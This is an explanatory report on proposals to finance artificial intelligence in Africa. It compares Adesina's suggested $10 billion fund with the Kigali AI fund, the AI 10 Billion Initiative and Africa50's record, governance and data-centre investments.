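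The bank and UNDP run a programme that prepares projects and introduces them to investors, each of whom then decides whether to invest. Despite its name, the initiative does not seem to be a fund, since the bank and UNDP have not described a common pool of money with shareholders and a manager.

In October the two organisations said they would start in each country by analysing where AI could raise productivity. They would then choose public and private projects, prepare them for financing, and bring governments, investors and regional economic bodies together to fund them. UNDP's examples of the intended results are spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories and help with diagnosis in clinics. These are close to the World Bank's "small AI", and much cheaper than a large data centre.

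The bank and UNDP will begin with five countries, which they did not name in their October announcements, and plan to reach twenty by the end of 2027. They speak of "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, a looser word than "mobilising" that could cover money governments and companies would have spent anyway. Divided equally among twenty countries, $1 billion a year is $50 million each, enough to build and equip about 1.3 MW of AI data centre at Epoch AI's cost figure.

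It is unclear how much of the $10 billion anyone has promised. Nicholas Williams, who manages the bank's technology operations, said in December 2025 that the bank was "ready to release investment" for AI, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). But the bank did not say in its launch announcement how much it would contribute. Its planned ten-month roadshow to find partners should be ending about now, and in October the bank was still inviting governments, development banks, private investors and charities to join.

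The organisers have also lowered their jobs figure. At the launch they hoped the initiative would lead to up to 40 million new jobs by 2035, and in October they said it could contribute to 25 million. Neither the bank nor UNDP explained the change in its October announcement. The first figure probably came from the bank's productivity study, which projected 35 million to 40 million new digital jobs across Africa, according to BusinessDay. That projection was for the whole economy if AI spread widely, and the bank may since have decided not to attribute all those jobs to one programme.

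Creating even the lower figure of 25 million jobs with $10 billion would mean spending $400 per job, and the original target implied $250. The Kigali fund's target implied $24,000 per job, if it meant 500,000 jobs in each of the five years to 2030. No employer could create a lasting digital job for $400, so nearly all of the 25 million would have to come from businesses that expanded because they used AI, with most of the money coming from outside the fund.

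### Africa50

Africa50 took five years to go from plan to first investment. The African Union and the African Development Bank launched the plan in 2012, when Donald Kaberuka led the bank, and African finance ministers approved a charter the next year. The company was formed in 2014, with Morocco as its host. It started work in 2016 with one employee and invested in Egypt's Benban solar park in 2017, according to Africa50's *Annual Report 2025*. At the same pace, Adesina's fund would make its first investment in late 2031, halfway through the ten years he gave for raising $50 billion.

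Thirty-three African countries own shares in Africa50. So do the African Development Bank, Morocco's central bank, the central bank of eight West African states, and South Africa's Public Investment Corporation, which invests on behalf of Africa's largest pension fund. Africa50 (2026) announced that Africa Re, a reinsurance company, had signed an agreement in June 2026 to become the 38th shareholder.

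The president of the African Development Bank chairs Africa50's board. Adesina held both jobs until 2025, when Sidi Ould Tah succeeded him. The board also has independent directors. Professional managers run the company on a commercial basis, and it invests mainly by buying shares in infrastructure projects. It has more than 120 staff.

Africa50 had $1.4 billion under management in August 2025, according to TechAfrica News' *Africa50 Surpasses $1.4 Billion in Managed Assets, Becomes Continental Powerhouse* (2025). Adesina said the companies in its portfolio were worth more than $8 billion in total. That total has since passed $9 billion, across 34 projects in 33 countries, and Africa50 wants it to reach $20 billion within five years, according to *Infrastructure investor Africa50 targets $20B portfolio* (Onukwue, 2026).

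The larger figures include everything that partners and lenders have put into the projects, so they don't show how much of that money Africa50 attracted. This also limits what can be concluded from the ratio of $8 billion to $1.4 billion, which is almost 6 to 1 and looks better than the mobilisation ratio Adesina needs. At Benban, for instance, Africa50 invested alongside a Norwegian power company and Norway's development investor, which may have invested without it.

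Africa50's returns are respectable. Its main investment arm reports an average return of 10.4% a year before costs, and that arm's net income more than doubled in 2025 to $24.4 million. It has recovered 38.4% of the capital it invested, through dividends and the sale of two investments. A separate arm, which prepares projects and then sells them, has received an average of $1.80 for each dollar it put into the projects it has sold. This arm's revenue fell from $11.6 million to $6.8 million in 2025 because its revenue depends on when sales happen.

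In 2021 Africa50 launched the Infrastructure Acceleration Fund to attract pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors. This is the closest precedent for what Adesina wants the anchor to do:

- In 2023 the fund reached its first close with $222.5 million, including commitments from 16 African institutions.
- By August 2025 it had $275 million from more than 20 African institutions.
- By the end of June 2026 it had about $330 million from 26 investors, 23 of them African.

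Adesina said in 2025 that the fund showed more institutional confidence in African infrastructure than any earlier effort. If so, it is a good sign that institutions will invest, but the amounts were small. The 26 investors committed an average of about $12.7 million each, and Adesina would need nearly 800 investors of that size to reach $10 billion. The fund also took four years to make its first investment, in a Moroccan company that handles grain at ports, even with a well-known manager and the African Development Bank's reputation to help it.

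Africa50 already invests in data centres, which Adesina's fund might also buy. It owns stakes in Raya Data Center in Egypt and in PAIX, which has data centres in Ghana and Kenya. It added to its investment in PAIX in 2025 and has signed a preliminary agreement with Mozambique's communications ministry to build a data centre in Maputo.

### Other institutions launched under Adesina

Under Adesina, the bank founded the Africa Investment Forum in 2018 with eight other institutions. The forum introduces investors to African projects, much as his new summit does. By August 2025 it had attracted more than $225 billion of "investment interest", according to TechAfrica News. Expressing interest doesn't commit investors to anything, so the figure doesn't show how much they went on to invest. The same caution applies to the $50 billion, which Adesina could announce within a year or two if he counted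 expressions of interest.

The Alliance for Green Infrastructure in Africa, another of Adesina's ideas, has moved more slowly but has raised money. It has a fund, managed by Africa50, that pays for feasibility studies and design work before a project is ready for construction loans. The fund reached its first close in 2025 with $118 million of public, commercial and charitable money. In August 2026, Italy's Cassa Depositi e Prestiti committed $40 million and France's Proparco $10 million, according to allAfrica's *Africa50 Secures $50m From European Dfis for Green Infrastructure Fund* (2026). If none of that was in the earlier total, the fund now has about $168 million.

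Britain's development investor, British International Investment, is also putting $20 million into an Africa50 fund, according to *BII Invests $20 in Africa50 Fund to Back African Infrastructure* (Musoba, 2026). European development lenders are therefore still willing to back an African manager they know, in amounts of $10 million to $40 million.

| Fund or programme | Promised or targeted | Committed |
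|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (Kigali) | $60 billion | None announced |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | No total announced |
| Africa50 | $20 billion of projects by 2031 | $1.4 billion under management (August 2025) |
| Africa50's Infrastructure Acceleration Fund | – | About $330 million (June 2026) |
| Africa50's green infrastructure fund | – | $118 million (2025), then $50 million (August 2026) |
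| Adesina's proposed fund | $10 billion | None announced |

### A new body or part of an existing one

Adesina's fund could be a new institution, an account inside the African Development Bank, or a fund managed by Africa50. A new institution could have rules written for AI and staff who understood both chips and power stations. But before it could invest, its founders would have to agree on a charter, a host country, a chief executive and voting rights, which could be slow, judging by Africa50's first five years.

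Setting up the AI fund as an account inside the African Development Bank would be quicker. The bank's group includes the Nigeria Trust Fund, a separate pool that Nigeria's government created with the bank in the 1970s. A government that wanted to make the first commitment to an AI fund could set up a similar pool and use the bank's lawyers, auditors and country offices from the start. But the bank mostly lends, and start-ups with no revenue need an investor who will buy shares in them and accept that most of those shares may become worthless.

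Africa50 buys shares, and it has shown with the green infrastructure fund that it can manage donors' money for a special purpose. But a $10 billion fund would be seven times as large as everything Africa50 managed in August 2025, when it had about 100 staff. It might need several hundred more staff, though not 700, because large deals need fewer people per dollar. Few people have invested in both AI and African infrastructure. Africa50 could more sensibly start with $500 million for data centres and raise more if that went well.

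The bank's current leadership will probably prefer to use an existing institution. Ould Tah is promoting the New African Financial Architecture for Development, which is meant to get Africa's financial institutions to work together and raise more of the continent's own savings. Under it, the bank signed a declaration of intent in June 2026 with a forum of African sovereign wealth funds to create investment platforms for cross-border infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and African Sovereign Wealth Fund Forum Deepen Partnership* (2026). An AI fund could be one of those platforms. Ould Tah would find it harder to support a separate $10 billion institution that his predecessor designed and that competed with the bank's own AI programme.

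Africa50's history also suggests that a fund's legal form matters more than the size of its announcement. Africa50 came out of the Programme for Infrastructure Development in Africa, which the African Union launched in 2012. According to News Ghana, that programme has been repeatedly delayed and short of money ever since. Africa50 did better, probably because it was a company whose shareholders had paid for their shares and expected a return. The Kigali fund has the support of more governments than the 20 that backed Africa50 at its founding, but none of its supporters has bought a stake.

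### How countries would share the benefits

Dividing the $10 billion equally among the African Development Bank's 54 African members would please every government but achieve little. Each would get about $185 million, enough for a data centre of about 5 MW. Sites of that size cost more to run per megawatt than larger ones, and many would have few customers.

Allocating the money by demand would create the opposite problem. Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received more than 83% of the money invested in African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to figures News Ghana attributes to Lerato Mataboge, an African Union commissioner. A fund that sought only the best returns would probably add to that concentration, and the governments of the other 50 countries would have little reason to contribute.

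The Kigali declaration offers a compromise, since its signatories committed to regional data centres and to computing power for every part of the continent. If half of Adesina's $10 billion went on data centres and were divided equally among five regions, each region could build and equip about 26 MW of capacity, before paying for electricity or replacement chips. That is large enough to be efficient, but a Central African site would have far fewer paying customers than a Southern African one, so the fund might have to subsidise it for years.

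Countries without a data centre would want something in return for their money. The host country gets the construction work, jobs and taxes, so it could provide the land and power cheaply, and the other countries could receive a fixed number of computing hours for their universities and ministries. Those countries would need a contract that the host could not cancel after an election, and they would need to know which country's law applied to their data. Otherwise they would depend on a neighbour instead of an American supplier.

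It might be simpler to have different rules for different kinds of spending. Managers could place data centres and start-up investments where they expect to earn the money back. They could share out doctorates, language work and computing time by population or need, since a student in Malawi can use a computer in South Africa. Africa50 spreads its investments widely partly through projects that serve several countries, such as a bridge between Senegal and The Gambia, and countries can share computing power even more easily.

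### Choosing projects and limiting political influence

The existing bodies are not well suited to choosing investments. The Africa AI Council includes ministers whose countries would apply for money, and executives of Google, Microsoft and Orange, which could be the fund's suppliers, tenants or competitors. These conflicts of interest matter little while the council only gives advice. If it approved projects, a Microsoft executive could vote on whether to finance a rival's data centre.

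Governments could instead set the fund's general rules and leave the choice of projects to its managers. The rules might limit how much the fund invests in any one country or with any one company, and reserve a share for poorer countries. A board with a majority of independent directors would approve the largest investments, and any director with an interest in one would leave the room. Pension funds would be useful shareholders because they would have to answer to their members if a project was chosen to please a minister.

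Keeping governments out altogether would be a mistake, because a data centre needs permits, land and a power connection, and governments can help with these. Africa50 presents its access to governments and regulators as one of its main advantages. But government shareholders can also press for a favourite project, and the head of a bank owned by governments chairs Africa50's board. Africa50's returns suggest that government influence has not stopped it from investing sensibly, although its record is short, with only two completed sales.

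Corruption is a reasonable fear for a larger and better-known fund. News Ghana claims that African countries have lost billions of dollars meant for digital identity systems, telecoms and online government to opaque contracts and stalled projects, but it names no cases. It recommends public disclosure of every investment and outside audits that national politicians cannot influence. Both would cost far less than one failed data centre, and the organisers could write them into the founding documents, before any official has a contract to protect.

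Allocating votes is harder, because the countries with the best claim to control an African fund have the least money to put in. In a $10 billion fund with votes proportional to contributions, the UAE would have 10% of the votes if it contributed $1 billion. African governments would together have less than 2% if they contributed as much as they pledged to the African Development Fund.

Africa50 avoids this problem because African countries and institutions own the company, while foreign development lenders invest in the separate funds it manages. Italy's $40 million bought a share of one fund but no vote in the company that runs it. Adesina's fund could copy this structure, but a backer supplying the first $1 billion or $2 billion would ask for far more influence than one supplying $40 million, and might well get it.

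The fund would also need a conflict-of-interest rule for Adesina. If he chaired it or sat on its board, he could be judging projects from paying clients of his investment summit. He could avoid this by staying out of those decisions or by having no part in running the fund.

### Would another fund duplicate these?

One argument against another fund is that it would probably finance much of what existing efforts already cover. The Kigali declaration covers infrastructure, companies, training and research, which is almost everything Adesina asked for in Lagos. The AI 10 Billion Initiative has nearly the same scope and the same $10 billion headline figure, and Africa50 already invests in data centres.

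African governments are also planning smaller funds. Member states of the East African Community have committed to a Regional AI Technologies Fund that would use blended finance, iAfrica reported. Morocco plans a $256 million start-up fund to develop AI at home and import less of it (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*). That amount is more than half of what all African start-ups working on AI or in related areas raised between 2021 and 2025.

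A $10 billion fund that duplicated existing ones would add management fees. At 1% a year, these would come to $100 million annually, or $1 billion over a decade, which is more than the earlier estimate for 5,000 doctorates. Ministers and donors would have to attend another set of meetings, and several funds could compete for the few African projects that are ready for investment. Ould Tah considers the shortage of well-prepared projects as serious a constraint as the shortage of finance, and a new fund would make the project shortage worse unless it also paid to prepare projects.

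Supporters of a new fund can reply that these institutions finance different things. Africa50 buys shares in infrastructure and expects a commercial return, so it is unlikely to pay for a doctorate or a Hausa speech collection. Morocco's fund is limited to Morocco. The AI 10 Billion Initiative prepares projects but apparently has no money of its own to pay for them, which Adesina's fund could supply. The Kigali fund has no money yet, so it can hardly compete with a new fund.

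The reply is convincing for only some of the spending. A separate fund for commercial data centres would duplicate Africa50, which already has the staff, the shareholders and a portfolio in three countries. Start-up funding overlaps with Morocco's plan and the AI 10 Billion Initiative, though many countries have no fund of their own. Several of these plans include university computing, doctorates and language data, but no Africa-wide fund seems to have committed large sums to them.

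Adesina could also present his fund as the first $10 billion of the $60 billion that 52 governments have endorsed. He would not have to persuade them of the idea again, and they could point to the fund as a result of their declaration. But he would inherit their disagreements about who pays, and perhaps a council that expected a say in the spending. The AI 10 Billion Initiative would be an easier partner because two organisations back it and it has a list of stages and a plan for its first twenty countries.

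A fund that left data centres to Africa50 and start-ups to others would need about $3.7 billion over ten years, much less than the $10 billion Adesina proposed. It would spend this on university computing, developers, doctorates and languages, and would have to raise most of it as grants from donors who have just cut their aid to Africa.
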